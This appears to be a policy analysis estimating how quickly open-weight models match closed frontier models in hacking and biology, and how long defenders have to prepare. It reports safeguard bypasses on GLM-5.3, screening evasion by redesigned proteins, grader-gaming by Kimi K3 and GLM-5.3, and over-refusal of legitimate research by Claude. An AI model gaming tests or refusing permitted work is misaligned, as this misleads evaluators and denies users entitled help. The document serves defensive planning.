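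Vendors of equipment that customers are slow to update face a harder choice, because publishing a fix reveals the flaw to attackers months before most customers install it. Keeping quiet is safe only while nobody else finds the flaw. VulnCheck counts over 1,600 of Anthropic's findings as duplicates, up from two in early September, and takes this as a sign that other people find and fix the same flaws when reports are delayed too long. Some of the duplicates could be repeats within Anthropic's own list, but a vendor should not assume that a flaw its model has found will stay secret for long.

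A short delay can still be useful if the vendor uses it to prepare customers. The vendor can tell the largest operators privately that an important update is coming, help them schedule a shutdown, and publish the details once they have installed the fix. Customers who still cannot install it should get instructions for disconnecting the equipment before the fix becomes public.

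## Making the same estimate for biological threats and scientific models

A vendor can fix a software flaw within days, and an attacker can start using a newly published model the same week. In biology, defence and attack both take longer, because defenders can't update people's immune systems remotely, and an attacker with a capable model still needs a laboratory, materials and practice before they can hurt anyone. The lag between models is also less useful to defenders, because developers publish many specialised scientific models as soon as they finish them.

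### How far open-weight models trail in biology

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is less useful here than it was for hacking. Its biology test measured how often and in how much detail models answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were correct, so it can't be used to estimate a lag. GLM-5.2 answered more often and more fully than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. According to The Next Web, SaferAI did compare the models' ability on biology tasks and found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

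LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* puts Kimi K3 close to Opus 4.6 on short tasks in drug development and the analysis of large biological datasets. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Kimi K3's weights were due in late July, so the lag was between five and six months. But Kimi K3 kept reasoning about a "grader", even when there wasn't one. This suggests that its training focused heavily on tests and that its scores may overstate its usefulness in real work.

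Tests written by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, allow a more detailed comparison. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives scores on three of the same tests for 13 open-weight models, including the company's own, Beam.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Best open-weight model | Time to match GPT-5.5 |
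|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory methods | 56.2% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | About 3 months |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with viruses of special concern | 64.7% | 61% (Beam) | No match after 6 months |
| World-Class Biology | Very rare expert knowledge | 53.2% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | No match after 6 months |

The lag on rare knowledge may be longer still. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, got 56.2% on World-Class Biology, counting only the questions it agreed to answer. If it would have done as well on the 16% it refused, open-weight models had still not caught up on this test in November, about 11 months later. However, SecureBio and Reflection AI used different graders for World-Class Biology and possibly different versions of the pathogen test, so I would not rely on a difference of a few points. A planner would do better with a single scale,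 and SecureBio now publishes one, the Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as the ECI.

For some threats, the lag no longer matters because open-weight models have already passed the relevant level. According to SecureBio, a score of 31% on the pathogen test beats the median expert, even though the experts answered questions matched to their own fields. All 13 open-weight models scored at least 48.3%, including gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025. Defenders who fear a model that answers written questions about dangerous viruses better than a typical specialist therefore have no time left before that capability spreads.

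Most of these models also do little to prevent misuse. Reflection AI gave each one 398 high-risk requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of them, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%, while none of the other ten refused more than 35.9%.

The developer of a closed model can correct it if it refuses too few harmful requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with its separate safety filters off, refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading DNA suppliers' order checks. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, and the next version refused all such requests.

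Strict safeguards can delay defenders too. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused to research a method for removing human DNA from patient samples, a step that helps laboratories find the microbes that made someone ill. Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model both answered, and an expert scored their best reports at 85%. Giving vetted users access can reduce this problem. OpenAI has given a model called GPT-Rosalind to biodefence partners, according to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*.

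### Scientific models that are public from the start

Specialised scientific models do narrower jobs than chatbots, such as predicting the shape of a protein, learning patterns in DNA or designing new molecules. Many come from universities, which usually publish their work in full. If a design tool can be downloaded the day it is announced, the lag is zero, so defenders get no head start.

AlphaFold 3 is the best-documented case of a developer holding such a model back. On 8 May 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced the model, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and many drugs. DeepMind published a paper without the code, and outsiders could use the model only through a website that limited how many predictions they could make and which molecules they could enter. After many scientists objected, DeepMind promised to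 release the code within six months.

Other groups released similar models before DeepMind published AlphaFold 3's code. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 in late August. On 9 September, the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, which came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy on several kinds of prediction. DeepMind published its code on 11 November and offered the weights to academics on request. Within days, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, which companies could use too.

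The lag was therefore about four months, although DeepMind held back its own model for six. Others reproduced the model quickly because the paper explained the method in detail, most of the training data came from a public database of protein structures, and training it took far less computing than training a frontier language model. Defenders had no special advantage during those four months, since the website was open to everyone on the same terms.

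AI agents could make this kind of reproduction even faster. In one of SecureBio's tests, an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool using only the scientific papers. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, and in some cases did better than the published results. Keeping the code private may soon give defenders very little extra time if the paper describes the method well.

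Private data is harder to copy. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, expects gaps in data to widen the divide between open and proprietary tools. If a company trains a model on years of its own experiments, the lag is probably longer than AlphaFold 3's four months. But public tools are improving too. In December 2025, the University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, a protein design model, as open-source software. NTI reports that it is about ten times faster than its predecessor and does jobs that used to require several models.

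Many of the tools that worry specialists are already public. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools and put 13 in the highest category of misuse risk. Eight of the 13 were fully open. In a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% had any safeguards.

### Leaving dangerous data out

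The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2, a model of DNA, in February 2025. As Moonshot did with hacking material, the institute left the most dangerous data out of training, in this case the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, animals and plants. As a result, Evo 2 performed poorly on these viruses.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, James Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well this protection lasts by training Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. Afterwards, the model was better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it had not seen. It could also pick out coronavirus mutations that help the virus escape immunity, but only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.6 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

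So leaving data out does not permanently remove a capability from an open-weight model, at least when the missing data is public. Black and colleagues recovered some ability to predict sequences, but they did not show that the model could design a working virus, which is a very different ability. Excluding the data probably delays a skilled user by the time it takes to collect the sequences and retrain the model, and it may completely stop a user who lacks those skills. *ViroBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests DNA models on both classifying and generating viral sequences, should make it easier to measure how much ability returns.

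Another weakness of language models is that a user can give them the missing information. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which a model trained without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant text. Nobody has yet tested whether such a model would do as well as a knowledgeable one on long, realistic tasks. Human experts are better than novices at searching for technical information, and the same may be true of models.

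### Why access is not yet ability

The best evidence on what a model adds in a real laboratory comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 77 of them could use the internet and leading AI models, while the other 76 had only the internet. All participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells.

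The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added near the end. The safety filters were off, so refusals are unlikely to explain much of the result.

Only 5.2% of the people with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but even this difference could have been due to chance. The AI group also got further on average. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

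So few people finished that these results do not rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made completing the central sequence 1.3 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.35. Since 6.6% succeeded without AI, even the top of that range implies a success rate of only about 16%. But the trial lasted about 156 working hours, and a determined attacker could spend much longer.

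The trial probably also understates what current models can do. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Bad advice therefore held participants back, as did their lack of hands-on skill, and better models would remove only the first obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same problems. Developers are also working on practical laboratory skills. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which an agent must interpret raw experimental data, such as ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

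Open-weight models had matched o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in general ability by April 2026, so the trial roughly shows how much help anyone could get from a downloadable model by then. Hong and colleagues published it almost eight months after the first session, which is longer than the roughly seven months that closed models have typically stayed ahead of open-weight ones. Defenders who wait for a trial of the newest models may therefore get the results after attackers can download equally capable ones.

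The trial left out getting the materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which a real attacker would have to do. NTI still considers the gap between what AI can compute and what someone can carry out in a laboratory "a significant constraint". That gap is much smaller for trained scientists. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

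General models may also help people use the specialised tools. In a set of nine SecureBio tasks, an agent plans a protein design project and runs tools such as AlphaFold 3. GPT-5.5 understood the tools well, but it refused so often that its ability was hard to measure. Experts who can already run an open design tool have access on the day of its release, but the lag in general models still matters for novices who need an agent to run it, because they have to wait for a capable agent without safeguards.

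The attackers' set-up time in the earlier formula for the window therefore has to include their remaining laboratory work. Suppose a closed model becomes a reliable guide to some kind of laboratory work in January, and an open-weight model matches it seven months later, in August. A group that starts from nothing in August and needs nine months could attack the following May, 16 months after the closed model appeared. A group that already has a laboratory, and lacks only the step the model helps with, might need two months and could attack in October. If the first model had been open from the start, the first group could have attacked after nine months and the second after two. Defenders rarely know how far a hidden group has got, so they should not count on the longer delay.

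### How long biological defences take

The COVID-19 vaccines are the usual benchmark for speed. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, almost 11 months later. It took about another 11 months for half the world's population to receive a first dose.

Design took very little of this time. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the sequence for their vaccine within two days, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Trials and manufacturing filled most of the rest of the year. A perfect AI predictor would have saved only days, because years of work on related coronaviruses had already shown which protein to target. For an unfamiliar pathogen, a good predictor could save much more time.

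In 2021, the G7 countries backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Meeting it requires years of preparation before an outbreak, including developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, agreeing on trial plans and keeping factories ready. The 100 days also start only once someone has detected the pathogen. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats detection as a separate part of defence and uses COVID-19 as a stress test of existing monitoring systems.

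Even 100 days is a long time in a fast outbreak. If cases double every week, they grow about 20,000-fold in 100 days. If masks and cleaner air slow the doubling time to three weeks, they grow 27-fold. Physical protection therefore gives a fast vaccine time to work, and it helps against any airborne disease, including ones nobody predicted.

Buyers can get protective equipment quickly in normal times, but manufacturers are slow to increase production in a crisis. The manufacturer 3M took most of 2020 to raise its US output of N95 masks from about 22 million a month to about 95 million. A hospital with 1,000 staff who each use one disposable mask a day would need 300,000 masks to last ten months. It could instead buy 1,000 reusable respirators and spare filters, which would take up much less room and could arrive within a few months.

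Work to clean indoor air can start just as soon but takes much longer to finish. A school can put portable filters in its classrooms within weeks. But ventilation systems last 15 to 20 years, so if owners improve them only when they wear out, 15% to 20% of buildings will have better ventilation after three years. Covering most buildings in that time would require subsidies or new rules.

DNA synthesis screening is meant to stop an attack earlier. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Many already do this voluntarily, but an attacker can look for one that does not. In spring 2026, NTI described the first serious bipartisan US bill to make screening compulsory. A law takes time to pass and enforce, and it does not bind suppliers abroad.

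Screening also has to keep up with design tools. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues showed that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening software no longer recognised them. They spent about ten months working on a fix with the software's makers, which is a useful measure of how long this type of repair takes. The improved software caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to still work. The problem will come back as models improve. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8% on SecureBio's newer test of getting past commercial screening software. Nobody ordered any DNA, so scores like this do not prove that a supplier would have filled the order.

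The table gives rough estimates of what a well-funded national programme could finish in each period.

| Defence | 6 months | 12 months | 36 months | Does it need a strong predictor first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Willing suppliers check every order and customer | Updated software catches most known types of redesign | Compulsory screening in several major countries | Only for redesigned sequences |
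| Protective equipment | Reusable respirators for hospital staff | Respirators for power, water and food workers | Large national stockpiles and reserve factories | No |
| Indoor air | Portable filters in clinics and some schools | Better filters in most hospitals and care homes | New ventilation in the most crowded public buildings | No |
| Detection | Genetic testing of wastewater at a few airports and cities | A basic national network | Routine detection of unfamiliar pathogens | Mostly for unfamiliar pathogens |
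| Vaccines and drugs | Stocks of existing drugs, agreed trial plans | One new vaccine, if it goes as well as in 2020 | Early trials of prototypes for several virus families | Useful for unfamiliar pathogens, rarely essential |

Defenders can start most of this work based on a forecast, before they have a strong predictor. This matters because attackers may get the predictor on the same day as defenders. Some work, such as teaching screening software to recognise a new model's designs, can only begin once defenders have the model. Even a few weeks of early access would help with that work, and a developer could provide it by giving the model to the makers of screening software before publishing the weights.

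A health ministry with only six months should probably spend first on respirators and portable filters, which protect people even if other defenses fail. It should start the 36-month projects, such as prototype vaccines and new ventilation, at the same time, although they will not be ready for the first threat.

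## Testing the method on Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful test of the method because several people forecast how long its lead would last, and open-weight models have since matched at least part of its ability. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and the lead times below count from that day unless stated otherwise.

### What people expected

Three people at Anthropic gave estimates at the time. Jack Clark, a co-founder, expected rival companies to have comparable models within months and open-weight developers to have them in 12 to 18 months. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, said 6 to 18 months. Jason Clinton, who works on the company's own security, said defenders had 7 to 10 months, followed by about 18 hard months. Two later forecasts used more data.

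| Forecast | Dates it implies |
|---|---|
| Clark: open-weight models in 12 to 18 months | April to October 2027 |
| Graham: 6 to 18 months | October 2026 to October 2027 |
| Clinton: 7 to 10 months | November 2026 to February 2027 |
| Anthropic, in June: many other companies in 6 to 12 months | December 2026 to June 2027 |
| scaling01, in July: Chinese models 9 to 14 months after the announcement | January to June 2027 |

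Clark was right about rivals. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month, and some people soon argued that it was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that people disagreed partly because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was very close to an early internal version, which some testers had used, but clearly behind the version Anthropic gave its partners in April. Several popular tests were also too easy to separate the two models. By June, OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber had beaten Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Defenders still had time, because OpenAI gave that model only to people it had approved.

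### What the method would have forecast

The method needs the size of the jump and the usual lag. For the jump, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into its Cyber ECI and fitted a straight line to progress since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). AISI had measured the usual lag at four to seven months.

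Adding seven months to the lag gives 11 to 14 months, or March to June 2027. Using Epoch AI's full interval for the jump widens the range to between seven and 20 months, or November 2026 to December 2027. If followers copied the jump immediately, only the lag would count, and an equally capable open-weight model would arrive between August and November 2026.

Nobody could have made this forecast in April, because Epoch AI published its analysis on 11 June and AISI published its lag estimate in July. AISI's internal tests of 2025 models had shown a longer lag of six to ten months. With that lag and the same jump, the method would have given 13 to 17 months, close to Clark's forecast. His forecast was therefore about as good as extrapolating from past lags allowed.

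The seven-month jump also applies mainly to building exploits, which is what most of the benchmarks measure. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded high-severity and critical flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so some of the rise came from spending more on the search. The start-up AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, though recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole program. A planner should therefore have added little or nothing for the jump when estimating how soon the ability to find flaws would spread.

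### When the window closed

GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model that was a serious candidate for matching Mythos Preview. Z.ai had planned to publish its weights around 28 August. Nathan Lambert wrote on 6 October that they had been out for more than a month, so they were released by early September at the latest. The release therefore came between 4.7 and 5 months after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

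Whether GLM-5.3 equaled Mythos Preview depends on the skill. It nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and Donweb's Spanish-language article *GLM-5.3* reports another close result, with GLM-5.3 building working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic treated this as the end of its model's exclusive lead. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Using simple techniques, they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells guarded models, so it benefits from warnings about unguarded ones, but not from admitting that a free model can do what its restricted one does. On 17 September, CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model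 for hacking.

GLM-5.3 was clearly weaker at long attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular gave it 13 scenarios, each requiring a chain of dependent steps. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. In those three, it moved between machines, built alternative routes through the network and repaired its own scripts when they failed.

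Even if GLM-5.3 had succeeded on every attempt at those three scenarios, it would have completed only 23% of all its runs. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed 29.2% on the same benchmark and Mythos 5 36.7%. GLM-5.3 was therefore behind both, unless Irregular had made the test harder since. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leaders. The closed model GPT-5.2 had begun the same progression in December 2025, more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights were released.

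Irregular also found a reason to distrust some tests of how well models find flaws. Its researchers had planted flaws in open-source code, and in about 80% of the successful runs they examined, GLM-5.3 had used memorized versions of the original code. Memorizing the original can help a model detect what a tester changed, but not find a flaw that was always there, as a real attacker must. Closed models did the same, so the problem makes high scores less meaningful but doesn't necessarily change the lag.

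Epoch AI's combined scale also puts GLM-5.3 behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the model six to seven months behind the closed frontier, counting to October. The gap is under five months if counted only to the release of the weights.

The scores suggest how far GLM-5.3 still had to go. Mythos Preview scored 165, GPT-5.5 162 and GLM-5.3 160, and Epoch AI put the first two about seven and three months ahead of the trend. Three points are therefore worth roughly four months, so the five points between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are worth about seven. On this scale GLM-5.3 arrived almost exactly where the usual lag would put it, having copied none of the jump, and the forecast of March to June 2027 was still on course. (This is a rough calculation, because Epoch AI added benchmarks between June and October.)

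The result is different for exploits alone. Open-weight models typically lag by five and a half months, and Mythos Preview was a jump of seven months, so an open-weight model should have taken over a year to match it. GLM-5.3 did so in less than five months, which put open-weight models nearly eight months ahead of their own trend. Axios reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically for exploit work, and the best open-weight score on ExploitBench more than doubled between June and August.

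Kimi K3.1 Pro then closed most of the remaining gap. Its weights came out on 4 November, just under seven months after Mythos Preview was announced, and AISI found it comparable to Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview's lead in whole attacks had probably gone too.

So the window had closed by early September for attackers who needed a model only to build browser exploits, and it closed on about 4 November for those who needed one to carry out a whole attack. Both dates are months before March 2027 and fit the forecast in which followers copy the jump. Graham's range included the November date, Clinton's missed it by three days, and Clark's range for open-weight models began five months too late.

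The earlier advice was to take the lag alone as the early end of the range and the lag plus the jump as the late end. A planner who followed it would have estimated a range of August 2026 to June 2027. Both dates fall in the first few months of that range. When developers can train directly for a skill, planners should give the early end most of the weight.

### What happened in October

Some people called that autumn's run of alarming news "Black October". On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the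 Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget recounts in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

The confirmed damage was small at first. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported on 26 October that attacks had succeeded against decoy servers, which a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but that nobody had reported mass exploitation. But five days is a short time, and a careful intruder may stay hidden for months.

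Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, adds critical flaws in GitLab, a service where programmers store and build software, and a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert gives the Binance incident little weight because thieves were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before these models existed. The Wall Street Journal reported that the people who respond to such emergencies were under strain. Lambert reads this as the system working, but it may also mean that responders would have little capacity left for a second emergency in the same month.

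October was therefore mostly a month of disclosures. Defenders had found the PHP flaws and spent two months preparing the announcement. A rising count of critical flaws can mean that software is getting safer, if the fixes reach users before attackers do. The number of successful attacks matters more for judging how long defenders have, but there is much less public information about it.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been survivable?

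Lambert doubted the alarm from the start. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert's first response to the model, Lambert conceded that hacking was a more tangible danger than the biological risks people had raised over GPT-4. The danger of an open-weight version depended on the model's actual capabilities and the state of the world's software, and outsiders knew little about either in April.

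By 6 October, Lambert was more confident. GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had crossed the threshold that Mythos Preview set, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden change in the level of danger. People who had forecast a catastrophe from such models had made a prediction that events could prove wrong. As examples, Lambert later cited Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, who had said that it "would be an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model, and Anthropic, which had written that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe".

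One problem with the argument is that GLM-5.3 arrived in September, after defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview and its rivals. Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox by then. A quiet September is therefore much stronger evidence about the effects of releasing such a model after that work than before it.

It was also early to judge GLM-5.3. Suppose a dangerous new model leads to a publicly known serious attack after three months on average, and that the attack is equally likely on any day. The chance of seeing none in the 39 days from 28 August to 6 October would be 65%. Someone who initially thought the model had a 50% chance of being harmless should have raised that to about 61%. The real change should be smaller, because attackers need time to set up and investigators need time to work out which tools they used. Nobody had publicly tied a serious attack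 to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, but developers have no usage records for downloaded models.

Lambert revisited the argument in a post on 30 October, after the disclosures and a rise in reported hacks. Lambert still largely stood by it but was "nervous about it", and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. Lambert also gave more credit to people who had forecast a period of instability but not a collapse. That position is close to Clinton's 18 hard months.

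Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Ament and colleagues showed that GLM-5.3 could build a web page that stole files from Firefox users, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. This is true, though criminals have long experience of luring people to websites, and writing the browser exploit used to be the harder part.

At least four explanations fit the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release, and they lead to different expectations.

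| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Such models were never as dangerous as people feared | Attacks stay near their old trend for a year or more, whether or not anyone had scanned the software |
| Harm trails capability | Attacks rise through 2027, and investigators find open-weight models behind more of them |
| Early patching prevented the harm | Attacks rise mainly on software that nobody scanned or updated |
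| Attackers have easier options | Attacks on previously unknown flaws stay rare until old flaws run out |

There is some evidence for the last explanation. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that opportunistic criminals do not need new flaws while years-old ones still work. Sanabria knew of attackers using AI to write phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of an attack, but had seen no increase in the use of unknown flaws. The article appeared on 16 September, less than three weeks after the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights, so it is better evidence about criminals' habits than about that model's effects. Sanabria also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job for them.

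The case for early patching is mixed. Ament and colleagues successfully attacked Firefox months after Mozilla's big round of fixes, so patching had not made Firefox safe from an attacker who watches for new fixes. Their attacks on Chrome failed, but nobody knows whether they would have succeeded in April.

To settle part of this, researchers could take, say, 20 programs that Glasswing's partners had scanned and 20 similar programs that nobody had. They could give GLM-5.3 the same budget to attack each program's April and September versions. If early patching mattered, the model should do much worse on the September versions of the scanned programs than on the April versions, and about equally well on both versions of the others. The researchers would have to leave out flaws that became public before the model's training ended, given how much it has memorized.

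Records of real attacks would help test the other explanations. Insurers and incident responders could report how often intruders used previously unknown flaws, how old the other flaws were, and whether there were traces of an AI agent. Companies that host open-weight models could use a common scale to report suspected attacks. If attacks begin to rise several months after a model's release and keep rising in software without new fixes, that would suggest that harm comes some time after the capability.

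For now, the delay and the easier options seem to explain the quiet better than patching alone. Lambert is probably right that an open-weight Mythos would not have brought down the internet within weeks. But the claim that April would have gone about as well as September has very little support, because defenders would have had no head start.

### A forecast for GPT-6 Astra

On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the model more access at the start than AISI had intended. Defenders who can use Astra have a new window before this higher level of ability spreads. Forecasting its length means estimating when anyone will be able to download a model that completes Zero Energy in at least half of its runs under the same conditions.

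| Input | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 September 2026 | Outsiders had tested Astra by this date |
| Lag | 3 to 9 months | AISI's 4 to 7 months, widened because followers differ |
| Jump | 7 months | No estimate for Astra, so the figure for Mythos Preview |
| Followers copy the jump | 60% | Two thirds of the remaining 90% |
| Followers do not copy the jump | 30% | One third of the remaining 90% |
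| Nobody publishes an equal by mid-January 2028 | 10% | A strict Chinese rule, or developers' own restraint |

The two-thirds figure comes from Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a chance from very few cases. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the estimated chance of success on the next trial is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Followers copied the jump in the only case so far, at least in the skills that matter most to attackers, so the estimate is (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or two-thirds. One case is weak evidence, but the rule at least keeps a planner from assuming that followers are certain to copy the next jump.

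If followers copy the jump, an equal arrives between mid-December 2026 and mid-June 2027. If they do not, it arrives between mid-July 2027 and mid-January 2028. Spreading the chances evenly over each period gives:

| Date | Chance that an open-weight equal exists |
|---|---|
| Mid-January 2027 | 10% |
| Mid-March 2027 | 30% |
| Mid-May 2027 | 50% |
| Mid-June 2027 | 60% |
| Mid-October 2027 | 75% |
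| Mid-January 2028 | 90% |

The consultancy Booz Allen has a faster forecast for its own test, which measures whether models can take full control of a simulated Windows network. According to Sanabria, only Mythos and Astra passed reliably in September, and Booz Allen estimated that all models would do so within six months, or by about March 2027. This test is probably easier than Zero Energy, since the open-weight GLM-5.2 had already passed it occasionally, so a later date for matching Astra is consistent with Booz Allen's estimate.

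If a company got its first useful results from Astra in mid-November, there is a 50% chance that its window is longer than six months and a 10% chance that it is shorter than two. If the company starts in mid-January instead, there is a 10% chance that the window has already closed. A hospital for which exposure is ten times as bad as hurrying should aim to finish its most urgent work by mid-January, even though the median forecast is later.

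Accounting for theft changes the estimate little for criminals. A theft rate of 0.1 a year raises the chance that the window has closed by mid-May from 50% to 53%. A rate of 0.5 a year, which is plausible for a leading intelligence service, raises it to 64%. A rival's closed model could also end the window early if it were as capable as Astra and had weak safeguards.

The forecast depends most on whether followers copy the jump. If copying and not copying were equally likely, the 50% date would move from mid-May to early August. The size of the jump matters less for the 50% date. If Epoch AI found that Astra was only three months ahead of the trend, that date would come about three weeks sooner, in late April, but the 90% date would move further, from January 2028 to mid-September 2027.

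Several events should prompt a new calculation. If an open-weight model completed Zero Energy even once, one that reliably matched Mythos Preview would probably be only months away. If China adopted a rule that raised the chance of nobody publishing from 10% to 50%, the chance of a match would not reach 50% until January 2028. If mid-June 2027 passed without a match, the quick-copying case would be ruled out, and the chance of a match would be 50% by mid-November 2027 and 75% by mid-January 2028.
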